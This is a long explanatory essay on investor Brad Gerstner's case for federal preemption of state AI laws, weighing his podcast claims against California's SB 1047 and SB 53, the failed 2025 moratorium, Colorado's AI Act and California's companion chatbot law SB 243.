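# Brad Gerstner's opposition to a patchwork of state AI regulation

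## Who Brad Gerstner is and why he wants one national AI law

Brad Gerstner is an American technology investor who argues that Congress should regulate artificial intelligence through one national law rather than let each state write its own. He founded the investment firm Altimeter Capital in October 2008, and by June 2025 it managed about $12.7 billion, according to WhaleWisdom's *ALTIMETER CAPITAL MANAGEMENT, LP*. He has hosted the podcast BG2 since 2023, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley co-hosted it for the first two years. He is also a guest on All-In, a technology podcast whose hosts include David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI and crypto adviser. Gerstner campaigned for Invest America, a programme of investment accounts for children that became law in July 2025.

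When Gerstner argued against state AI laws in October 2025, much of Altimeter's money was in companies that build AI or supply its developers. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* lists the firm's holdings at 30 September 2025, including $1.4 billion of the chip designer Nvidia (18.8% of the portfolio), about the same amount of Meta, and $602 million of Microsoft. These figures come from quarterly filings that cover shares traded on American exchanges, so they exclude Altimeter's stake in OpenAI, the private company that makes ChatGPT. That stake dates to at least October 2024, when Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, named Altimeter among the investors in a $6.6 billion funding round.

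### State law, federal law and preemption

A company that offers a chatbot across the United States has to obey federal law and the laws of each state where it has users. There is little federal law on AI. Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, noted in April 2026 that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework and that some states had begun to regulate AI. State legislators filed more than a thousand AI bills in early 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2025). Most bills fail, so this count reflects legislators' interest more than the rules companies have to follow.

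Federal preemption is Congress's power to override state laws. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this happens when the two conflict or when Congress intends to regulate a whole field alone. If the federal law explicitly forbids states to make or enforce certain laws, it is called express preemption.

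How much power states lose under a federal AI law depends on how Congress writes it. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids states to add anything. It can also block state law and put nothing in its place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes preemption as the idea that Congress should override state laws "with national-level standards". A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period, whether or not a federal law replaces them. The Senate voted down a moratorium 99 to 1 in 2025. It would have removed nearly all targeted state regulation of AI and "replaced it with nothing", in the words of the legal research institute LawAI. Gerstner objects to the number of separate rule sets, which a floor would not reduce, so a federal law would have to set a ceiling to meet his objection.

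### The argument of October 2025

Gerstner set out his case in two episodes of his podcast. In the first, BG2Pod's *AI Bubble, Stablecoin Boom, and Runnin' Down a Dream* (14 October 2025), which was Gurley's farewell as regular co-host, Gerstner said the two had often discussed the "concerning patchwork" of state rules. Critics use "patchwork" to mean many state AI laws with differing duties, definitions and deadlines. Gerstner raised the subject again because of Colorado's AI Act, which he had posted about on X the previous weekend, and a California law on companion chatbots that the governor had just signed. He returned to it on 31 October in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft.

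Gerstner's premise is that AI systems are "inherently interstate technologies", which nobody can keep inside one state. That is plainly true of a chatbot that runs in a distant data centre and serves the whole country. But the premise supports a national rule more strongly for some laws than for others. A company that builds an AI system typically offers the same model to everyone, so if California dictates how the company must test it, people in Ohio get the California-tested model too. A Colorado law on landlords who use software to help pick tenants governs what happens in Colorado, wherever the software came from. Even the venture capital firm a16z, which also complains about a patchwork, accepts that states may "police harmful conduct within their borders". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘Humans must stay in control’* that the National Governors Association drew a similar line in November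 2026, calling for a federal framework for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children.

Gerstner combines two complaints about the cost of state AI laws, that there are too many and that they are vague. On 31 October he said that fifty different laws would mire the industry in "needless compliance and regulation". Two weeks earlier he had said that he did not know how anyone would comply with the new state laws or enforce them, and that the result would be "uncertainty and litigation". A single national law would solve the first problem by definition, but it would solve the second only if Congress drafted more clearly than the states do. A vague federal law would spread the same uncertainty over the whole country at once. Jenner & Block's lawyers did expect the patchwork to create "uneven compliance burdens", which gives the first complaint some support, though their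 firm sells compliance advice and this was a forecast. Gerstner did not put a figure on the cost.

Weinberg argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent legislatures produce independent ideas and address problems that a single regulator would miss. He would have Congress set minimum rules on risks such as national security and let states go further. Gerstner did not address this argument in either episode. The argument does not show that compliance is cheap, but it does mean that uniformity has drawbacks too, especially while nobody knows which rules work.

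Gerstner thinks the burden falls hardest on what he calls "little tech", because small companies have no "phalanxes of lawyers". Much of the work of reading a statute, documenting a system and answering complaints is the same for a company of ten people as for one of ten thousand. If each state has its own law, a startup may be paying for that work many times over before it has any revenue. On 31 October he said that having fifty competing state laws "firebombs" the AI startup industry. How far that is true depends on whom each statute covers, since a legislature can exempt companies below a certain size.

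Gerstner also worries about competition with China. On 14 October he said state laws could at worst "set back our leading frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and hamper the United States in the race to stay ahead. He reminded Gurley of Gurley's own remark that China competes so well because engineers run it while lawyers run America. The contrast comes from Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, which the two had discussed in August 2025, according to BG2Pod's episode list.

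Gurley made the competition argument more fully. He said that if American companies must follow fifty sets of state rules and their foreign competitors face none, there is "zero chance" that this will not slow the American companies down. But a state law binds any company that serves that state's residents, so a Chinese company with customers in Colorado would owe the same duties there. Foreign companies also have rules of their own to follow, and Nadella remarked on 31 October that the European Union would write its own framework if the United States did not settle on one. American companies may well still spend time and money on their home market that rivals could spend elsewhere, but neither man estimated how much.

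Gurley, not Gerstner, made three other points on 14 October. He suspected that state legislators felt they had acted too late on social media and wanted to get ahead of AI, and he warned that well-meant rules can have the opposite of their intended effect. He also compared the patchwork to state licences for hairstylists, which keep them from taking their trade to another state, and said that if those licences are a problem, the AI patchwork is a bigger one.

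Gerstner's last argument was that the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act already forbid discrimination, and he called the new state provisions "broad overreach". He then insisted that the dispute was over who should regulate AI, not whether anyone should, and repeated to Altman and Nadella that nobody was asking for "no regulation". These two positions are slightly in tension. If existing federal law already deals with the harm, a new national statute on discrimination would be redundant, and moving the question from Colorado to Washington would in practice mean no new rule. Someone can argue in good faith that no new rule is needed, but that is a position on whether to regulate.

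### What he asked for

Gerstner's first remedy is national legislation, "to the extent it needs to be written", that addresses the concerns behind the state laws and still lets the industry move quickly. He did not say in these conversations what duties the law should impose, who should enforce it, or whether injured people could sue under it, so his description would fit either a strict federal regime or a very light one.

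He also wanted a moratorium on all state AI laws "until the federal government has time to act". Read literally, this has no end date and does not require Congress to act. Congress would also have to pass the moratorium, even though the moratorium is meant to make up for Congress's slowness. Six months after he spoke, Center Forward described a Congress that still had no framework. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether to preempt state laws at all. Had Congress adopted his moratorium in the autumn of 2025 and then moved no faster than it did, the states would have spent more than a year unable to act, with no federal rules in place. Gerstner could answer that a moratorium would have pushed Congress to act sooner,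 but it might equally have reduced the pressure to act.

His third idea was the most aggressive. He wondered whether, if states kept passing such laws, OpenAI or another company should "consider blocking the citizens of those states" until Washington resolved the matter. He said somebody needed to get the states' attention.

If a company carried out its threat to withdraw from a state, people and businesses who lost a tool they relied on would complain to their legislators, who might then repeal the law or refuse to pass the next one. The withdrawal would first hurt residents who had no part in making the law, including the people it was meant to protect. A company that withdrew alone would lose customers to any rival that stayed, and rivals who agreed to withdraw together would risk an antitrust case. It is hard to imagine a company carrying out the threat against California, the most populous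 state and OpenAI's home.

The idea also conflicts with his suggestion that state lines are meaningless to the software. If OpenAI can identify Colorado users well enough to block them, it can identify which users are owed a Colorado disclosure or right of appeal. He would have a good reply for laws about how a developer trains a model, since a company cannot easily train a separate one for each state, but a weaker one for laws about how the product treats its users. When he spoke with Altman two weeks later, he asked how worried Altman was about state laws but did not raise the blocking idea.

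### Altman's and Nadella's replies

Altman agreed with Gerstner, saying he was "very worried about a 50 state patchwork" and calling it a big mistake. He also said he did not know what OpenAI was supposed to do to comply with Colorado's law. That complaint is about one unclear statute and would apply even if no other state had passed an AI law.

Nadella also wanted a single federal framework and called safety very important, but he did not claim that state laws threatened Microsoft. He said that OpenAI and Microsoft would "figure out a way to navigate this", but that people trying to start a company would be in trouble. Gerstner replied that the patchwork would be very challenging even for companies that could afford to defend all the cases.

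Nadella's statement is decent evidence for the startup argument, because he runs one of the largest companies in the industry and could have pleaded hardship for Microsoft but did not. It also counts against the claim about the frontier labs. Startups mostly build on models that other companies have trained, and if those companies can cope with state law, then state law is unlikely to be the reason the United States loses its lead. Gerstner could still argue that coping is expensive and takes engineers away from better work, or that a country with fewer startups gets less use out of the models it has. Those claims are reasonable but milder than the one he made on 14 October.

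In the first half of 2026, investors, Gerstner among them, did not act as though state legislatures were about to cripple the leading AI companies. OpenAI (2026) closed a $122 billion funding round on 31 March, and Tarre's *OpenAI raises USD $122 billion in record AI funding* (2026) lists Altimeter among the investors. On 28 May Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, announced a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion, with Altimeter as one of four lead investors. States kept passing AI laws during this period. Fortune's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026) lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon among those that did so in the first half of the year. Fundraising cannot show how the labs would have fared without those laws, and a new statute often takes months to come into force.

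### His financial interest

Gerstner was open about his holdings. On 14 October he said he was an Nvidia shareholder. On 31 October, when he pressed Altman on OpenAI's spending, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's OpenAI shares, and Gerstner said later in the episode that he was "a buyer, not a seller". Both stakes came up in discussions of markets, so someone who heard only the parts about regulation would not have learned of them.

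Gerstner's interest is direct, because one of his objections to Colorado's law was that it would send liability "back at the frontier model level", meaning to companies like OpenAI. OpenAI had itself asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws in March 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*, 2025). Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI when the three men spoke on 31 October. Their agreement that day is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people would be.

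His stake in the industry has since grown. On 16 November 2026 he said on CNBC that Altimeter aimed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic's IPO, five times his largest previous IPO investment, according to International Business Times' *Altimeter Plans $5 Billion Anthropic IPO Investment* (2026). He said the same day that he had cut Nvidia from a large position to a small one over the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Brad Gerstner trims NVIDIA and bets $5 billion on Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Yet on 30 September Nvidia was Altimeter's largest reported holding, at 22.2% of a reported $10.3 billion portfolio, according to Agent402's *Altimeter Capital Management 13F holdings*. Either he sold most of that position in the following six weeks or he used "small" loosely.

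Gerstner's financial interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't prove him wrong. Anyone can read a statute to see whether it is vague or exempts small companies. His interests matter more where he offers only his own judgement, as he does on the damage to the labs. People with a stake in AI also don't all support preemption. Weinberg points out that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, opposed the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 and called it "far too blunt an instrument". A year later, Gerstner helped lead a $65 billion investment in Anthropic.

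## California's SB 1047 and the failed 2025 moratorium

Two legislative fights had already tested much of Gerstner's case before he made it in October 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the measure.

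### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, or training it further, with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds. It could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would only have risen with inflation, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington & Burling.

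SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", and the bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

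The bill made the attorney general its main enforcer. It gave injured members of the public no private right of action, though it left their rights under other laws unchanged. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would be about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages.

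The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an earlier, broader draft from March 2024, which had no dollar threshold and also covered any model likely to perform about as well as one above the computing limit. As training became cheaper, that test would have covered smaller and smaller companies. The draft also would have required developers to certify their safety findings under penalty of perjury. Before the final vote, legislators added a dollar threshold and removed the other two provisions. Anthropic pressed for some of the changes, according to Fortune (2024).

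### Arguments for and against the bill

Supporters of SB 1047 wanted safeguards in place before a disaster. In a press release from the office of the bill's author, Scott Wiener (California Senate District 11), Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly". Elon Musk also backed the bill, though he called the decision a "tough call". Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports concerns that it might hamper innovation. Axios describes Anthropic as a cautious supporter. More precisely, according to Fortune, Anthropic declined to endorse or oppose the final bill but told Newsom that California should have some framework, especially while federal lawmakers were doing so little.

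Some of Gerstner's fellow investors campaigned hard against the bill. Midha and Harris (2024), in *California's Senate Bill 1047*, presented the case of their employer, a16z. They warned that the bill regulated AI "at the model level" and was "the tip of the iceberg", with more than 600 AI bills pending around the country. The objection to regulating models is that it makes the maker of a general-purpose tool answer for what strangers do with it. The podcast Aarthi and Sriram credited another a16z partner, Martin Casado, with leading the opposition, and noted that prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

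Calvin thought the bill itself was modest. In *Nathan Calvin on California’s AI bill SB 1047* he said many opponents were really worried that "lots of other states" would do the same. Gerstner's worry about fifty state laws is similar but not identical. If other states had copied SB 1047 word for word, a developer would have faced many attorneys general enforcing a single set of duties.

### Gerstner's silence and the startup argument

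Gerstner made no known public statement on SB 1047 in 2024. On 23 September, with the bill awaiting Newsom's decision, he and Gurley recorded BG2's *Ep16. Nuclear Update, AI Fast & Furious, State of VC* (2024). They discussed the future of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which was also on Newsom's desk, but not the bill. After the veto, he gave a long interview to the Hoover Institution (2024), in which he called himself a "limited government proponent" and worried about watching "people turn against entrepreneurs" in California. He didn't mention the bill there either. His later argument can be applied to SB 1047, but that doesn't establish what he thought of the bill at the time.

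In the same interview he endorsed Gurley's warnings about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to their own advantage. One common form is a rule that big companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. SB 1047 doesn't fit that pattern well, since three of the largest companies it would have regulated opposed it.

His argument about "little tech" also applies poorly to SB 1047, at least when it comes to direct duties. A startup that never spent $100 million training a model, or $10 million fine-tuning a covered one, would have owed the state almost nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, made this the main point of his *Guide to SB 1047* and added that only a new law could change it. Some young companies, including ones Gerstner invests in, do spend more than $100 million on a single model, but they can also pay for lawyers.

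The better objection concerns startups that build on another company's model. Meta, for example, publishes the parameters of its models for anyone to download and adapt. SB 1047 would have required the developer of such a model to take reasonable care to prevent both the original and altered copies from causing a critical harm. A company can't recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models, and startups that relied on them would have lost a free resource. The final text eased this problem by limiting the duty to be able to shut a model down to copies that the developer controlled. Any estimate of how much Meta would still have withheld is a guess.

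Opponents also warned that California might lower the thresholds later. Congress could do the same to a federal law, so this is a reason to distrust regulation in general, not just state regulation.

The bill's drafting gives some support to Gerstner's separate complaint about vagueness. One part of the definition of an altered copy covers models fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but at a cost above $10 million. Read literally, this seems to leave out the ordinary case of a small company adapting a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars. Inside Global Tech described the clause as requiring "at least" that many operations, but the final text says "not exceeding". A founder could reasonably have been confused about whether a cheap adaptation counted.

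SB 1047 supports Gerstner's premise that AI is interstate, since its testing rules would in effect have applied nationwide. His case for a single national rule is therefore strongest for laws on training frontier models. But his argument about startups is weakest for those laws, because they fall on the fewest and richest companies. The bill also contained a clause yielding to any federal law that preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time.

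### The veto and SB 53

Newsom objected to the bill's design. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

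Newsom wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. His veto spared the industry one large bill, but California still added many smaller laws to the patchwork that month.

Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation. On his Substack, thezvi, he pointed out that Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect" and was now rejecting it for leaving small developers out. He suspected lobbying or presidential ambition, which is plausible, but he could not prove it. He also warned that if a state regulates the uses of AI instead of the largest models, the duties spread to every business that deploys an AI system and keep growing in number. Colorado's AI Act, the law that provoked Gerstner in 2025, regulates uses, and it places a heavier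 burden on small companies than SB 1047 would have.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Legislators left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and yearly outside audits, so the law mostly requires disclosure. The revenue threshold exempts startups from its heaviest duties.

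### The ten-year moratorium

While California was working on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to make laws like it unenforceable. They put a moratorium into section 43201(c) of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that the House passed on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems include a lot of software that scores or ranks people, so the ban would have reached well beyond chatbots.

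The clause's exceptions would have let states keep enforcing criminal laws, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any comparable technology. For example, a customer defrauded by an AI company could still have relied on ordinary state fraud law. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing duties written specially for AI developers, such as publishing a safety protocol.

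Senate Republicans were using a budget process that lets a bill pass by simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. A later version would have required states to suspend their AI laws if they wanted part of a new $500 million fund. Opponents argued that the wording also endangered money from the existing $42 billion broadband programme.

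On 29 June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years. They also agreed to exempt state laws on matters such as children's online safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, provided those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Cruz voted for the amendment, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

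Gerstner said on BG2 on 31 October that Cruz had included "federal preemption" in the bill, but that the provision "got killed at the last second by Senator Blackburn". He blamed a poor understanding of AI in Washington and "doomerism", a dismissive word for the belief that AI may end in catastrophe.

Gerstner has the timing right, and the moratorium did pass one chamber. But "federal preemption" overstates what Cruz was offering by the end, because any state willing to give up the federal money could have kept its AI laws. The patchwork might therefore have survived in the states most determined to regulate, quite possibly including California.

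Blackburn could not have killed the measure alone. Republicans held 53 seats, so even with every Democrat on her side she needed at least three more Republicans. The final margin probably overstates the opposition in the Senate, since senators have little reason to go on record defending a provision they can see is lost. Still, the measure also had serious Republican opponents outside the Senate, including 17 governors who wrote to congressional leaders against it.

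"Doomerism" explains only a little of the moratorium's failure. Blackburn's concerns were about children and musicians rather than human extinction. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed protections of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act, and her home state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Fear of the unknown did influence some people. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and that nobody could tell what AI would be capable of in ten years. But Blackburn's demand for federal rules before any limits on the states is fairly close to the national law that Gerstner says he wants.

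### How strong is the case against a patchwork?

State legislators introduce a thousand or more AI bills in a year, a figure that supporters of preemption often cite, but far fewer become law. SB 1047, for example, passed both chambers but never became law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025, and some of those cover deepfakes or government use of AI rather than the products companies sell. Even so, a hundred measures in a year is a lot for a small company to track.

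There is less evidence on cost. The best-known estimate for a patchwork comes from privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that if all fifty states passed their own privacy laws, businesses could face more than $1 trillion over ten years in costs from other states' laws. This was a forecast, and it does not measure what AI companies have paid.

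Another argument is that one state's AI laws can be unfair to people in other states. Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who testified before the House Judiciary Committee, warned of "parochial, unneighborly state laws" that hold back AI development for all Americans. People in Ohio cannot vote out the California legislators who decide how a model is tested. Like Gerstner's interstate premise, this argument works better for laws on training than for a state's rules for its own landlords or employers, but the moratorium would have blocked both. a16z mainly objects to laws that regulate how companies build models "rather than targeting the harmful uses". Gerstner goes further than a16z here, since he also objected to Colorado's law.

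Supporters also appeal to the history of the internet. In 1996 Congress shielded websites from most liability for what their users post, overriding conflicting state laws, and in 1998 it temporarily barred states from taxing internet access, a ban it later made permanent. The industry flourished. Altman seemed to have something like this in mind when he told Gerstner "there's a reason we don't usually do that" for such technologies. But the two federal laws dealt with particular problems and left states free to act on others. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. By 2018 every state had one, with varying deadlines and definitions, and Congress had still not passed a general equivalent. American technology companies grew enormously under this patchwork, and millions of people learned of thefts they might otherwise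 never have heard about.

California's experience supports the claim that states can find and correct mistakes. Its legislators wrote a sweeping draft in early 2024, narrowed it, lost the bill to a veto and came back with a lighter law, SB 53, within 18 months. New York's governor then signed a frontier model law based partly on SB 53. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. OpenAI or Google can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, which is a nuisance but hardly a threat to the company. The burden would grow if twenty states each added their own form and deadline, or if two states imposed requirements that no single model could satisfy.

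Dario Amodei's objection to the moratorium is harder for Gerstner to answer, because Amodei also wanted a national standard. In the New York Times in June 2025, he proposed that Congress require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and limit the risks, and he accepted that such a law could then supersede state laws. He considered a ten-year ban with no federal plan too blunt for a technology that he thought could change the world within two years. The two men disagree mostly about whether state laws should stay in force until Congress replaces them, as Amodei prefers, or be suspended while the country waits for Congress, as Gerstner prefers.

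That order matters for Gerstner's statement that nobody was advocating "no regulation". Had the House version become law in July 2025, general state laws and existing federal laws would still have applied to the industry, but California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035 unless Congress lifted the ban sooner. Gerstner called the measure's defeat unfortunate, and a minute or two later asked for "agreed upon regulation at the federal level". These positions are consistent if he expected Congress to act soon after the ban began, though the measure did not require Congress to do so.

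## Colorado's AI Act and California's chatbot law

The two state laws Gerstner attacked by name in October 2025 regulate how AI products treat people, not how companies train models. Several of his claims about them do not match the official texts. His complaint that Colorado's law was hard to follow is better supported.

### What Colorado's AI Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision significantly affects a person's access to, or the cost of, education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. An AI output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision and could change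 the result. High-risk systems therefore include software that ranks job applicants, even if a manager makes the final decision, but not software that only schedules interviews.

The act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defines as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. It lists twelve such characteristics, as Gerstner said, including age, race, disability, reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. It also covers any other class that state or federal law protects.

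Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A developer had to give its customers documents on each high-risk system's training data, limits, testing and proper use, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If the developer learned that a system had probably discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. A developer that did all this would be presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state could try to rebut that presumption.

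Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to tell people before using a system to make a decision about them. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to explain the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the programme, the assessments and the public statement about its systems. To qualify, it had to use the system as the developer intended, avoid training it on its own data and pass on any impact assessment the developer supplied. It still owed people reasonable care, notice and an appeal. The act did not exempt small developers from their duties in the same way.

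The act also excluded chatbots that answer questions or make recommendations, as long as a usage policy banned discriminatory or harmful content. A chatbot lost this exclusion if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Companies had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless that was obvious.

### Gerstner's claims about Colorado

On 14 October Gerstner told BG2Pod listeners that if a chatbot "provides information that's used to discriminate", the maker of the frontier model is liable. If a landlord asks ChatGPT which of two people would make the better tenant and follows its answer, the chatbot becomes a substantial factor in a housing decision, so the exclusion no longer applies. But a developer's duty of care covered only discrimination "arising from the intended and contracted uses" of its system. If OpenAI had not offered ChatGPT for choosing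 tenants, it would probably not be in breach of that duty. If it had contracted to supply a tenant-screening system, it could be liable for failing to take reasonable care. Gerstner's claim fits the case of the contracted system, but he made it about chatbots in general.

His second claim was wrong. In BG2Pod's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* he said that the act "creates this whole new class of litigants", made up of anybody who claims an unfair impact from a chatbot. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, which expressly ruled out a private right of action. Even the legislature's short summary of the law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), mentions this "exclusive authority".

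People who suspected discrimination could still sue under existing civil rights law, which Gerstner had cited as a reason the new provisions were unnecessary. The act might have led to more of these suits, because rejected applicants would have received reasons and data sources that employers often don't disclose.

Gerstner also said that the act would take full effect "in February, I believe". On 28 August 2025, Polis had signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which moved the date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Plural's *SB 25B-004* (2025) gives 25 November as the day the postponement formally took effect, so the February date was technically still on the books when Gerstner spoke on 31 October, but no company needed to be ready by February. His argument does not depend on the month.

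### What SB 243 requires and who can sue

California's SB 243 is narrower and covers companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants.

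A company that offers companion chatbots to Californians must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish details of it on its website. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service. It must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027 it must report to the state each year on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it made.

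If the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Gerstner said that SB 243 lets any consumer sue over "any emotional harm that comes out of a chatbot". Individuals can sue, but only if they suffered an "injury in fact", meaning a real and concrete injury, because the company broke one of the law's rules. Someone heartbroken because an update changed a chatbot's personality has no claim under SB 243 if the company followed the rules. A successful plaintiff can get a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

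His worry about litigation still has some basis. SB 243 does not define injury in fact, exclude emotional harm or require a financial loss, so serious distress caused by a violation might well qualify. Any injured "person" can sue, which could include a parent who never used the chatbot. If 5,000 people each showed an injury from one violation, the company would owe them at least $5 million before legal fees. The law does not exempt small companies or give any company a set period to fix a mistake before someone sues. According to the National Law Review, California was the first state to let people sue over violations of safety rules for companion chatbots, so there are few precedents for how courts will read the law.

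### Two small companies

Suppose a delivery firm in Denver with twenty employees buys software to score job applicants. A startup built the software on another company's frontier model. Because the firm interviews the ten applicants with the highest scores, the software is a high-risk system and the firm is a deployer.

Under the 2024 act, the firm would have had to tell applicants about the software before using it to make decisions about them. It would have had to give rejected applicants an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal. If the firm discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days. It could have skipped the risk programme and the yearly assessments if it met the conditions for small deployers.

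The startup would have had a harder time because, as a developer, it would have had to provide the full set of documents and disclosures regardless of its size. The maker of the underlying model might also have had to give the startup documents if it had supplied the model for use in hiring.

Only the attorney general could have brought a case under the act against any of these companies. A 60-year-old applicant who thought the software had marked her down for her age could have sued under existing age discrimination law, but not over a missing notice or a poor impact assessment. SB 243 would not apply, because scoring job applications has nothing to do with companionship.

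A five-person company that offers a companion chatbot in California has to meet all the duties in SB 243, including the suicide protocol and the reminders for minors. If the company never wrote a protocol, and a user who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts got no referral and then injured himself, he could sue for his actual damages. He would have to show that the missing protocol caused the injury. If the company had a sound protocol and followed it, he would have no case under SB 243, though he might still have one under other laws.

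If the chatbot also had users in Colorado, the 2024 act would have required the company to tell them they were interacting with AI, unless that was obvious. The chatbot would not have counted as high-risk under the act, because it makes no decisions about jobs, housing or the other matters the act lists.

### Where his complaint has force

Altman told Gerstner that he would "love" Colorado to tell OpenAI how to comply with its AI Act. The act was fairly clear that, for ordinary use of ChatGPT, OpenAI could comply by keeping a suitable usage policy and disclosing that the chatbot is AI where users might not realise it.

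The act was less clear about what OpenAI should do when other companies built on its models. The duty of care covered "intended and contracted" uses, but developers of high-risk systems also had to document "reasonably foreseeable" uses. A general-purpose model has thousands of those, including hiring. OpenAI could reasonably have wondered whether selling access to a model that someone might use for hiring made it the developer of a high-risk system. The attorney general could clarify this through rules, but a court order from April 2026 still described them as forthcoming.

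The drafting also caused problems for small companies. One condition of the small-deployer exemption was that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Legislators presumably meant that if the system kept learning, it should not learn from the deployer's data. Read literally, though, the condition denied the exemption to small firms whose software had stopped learning before they bought it.

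SB 243 has a similar problem with its scope. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that companies may struggle to tell whether the law covers their products, especially general-purpose chatbots. Many people use ChatGPT for both work and companionship, and the law excludes business chatbots only if they have no other use.

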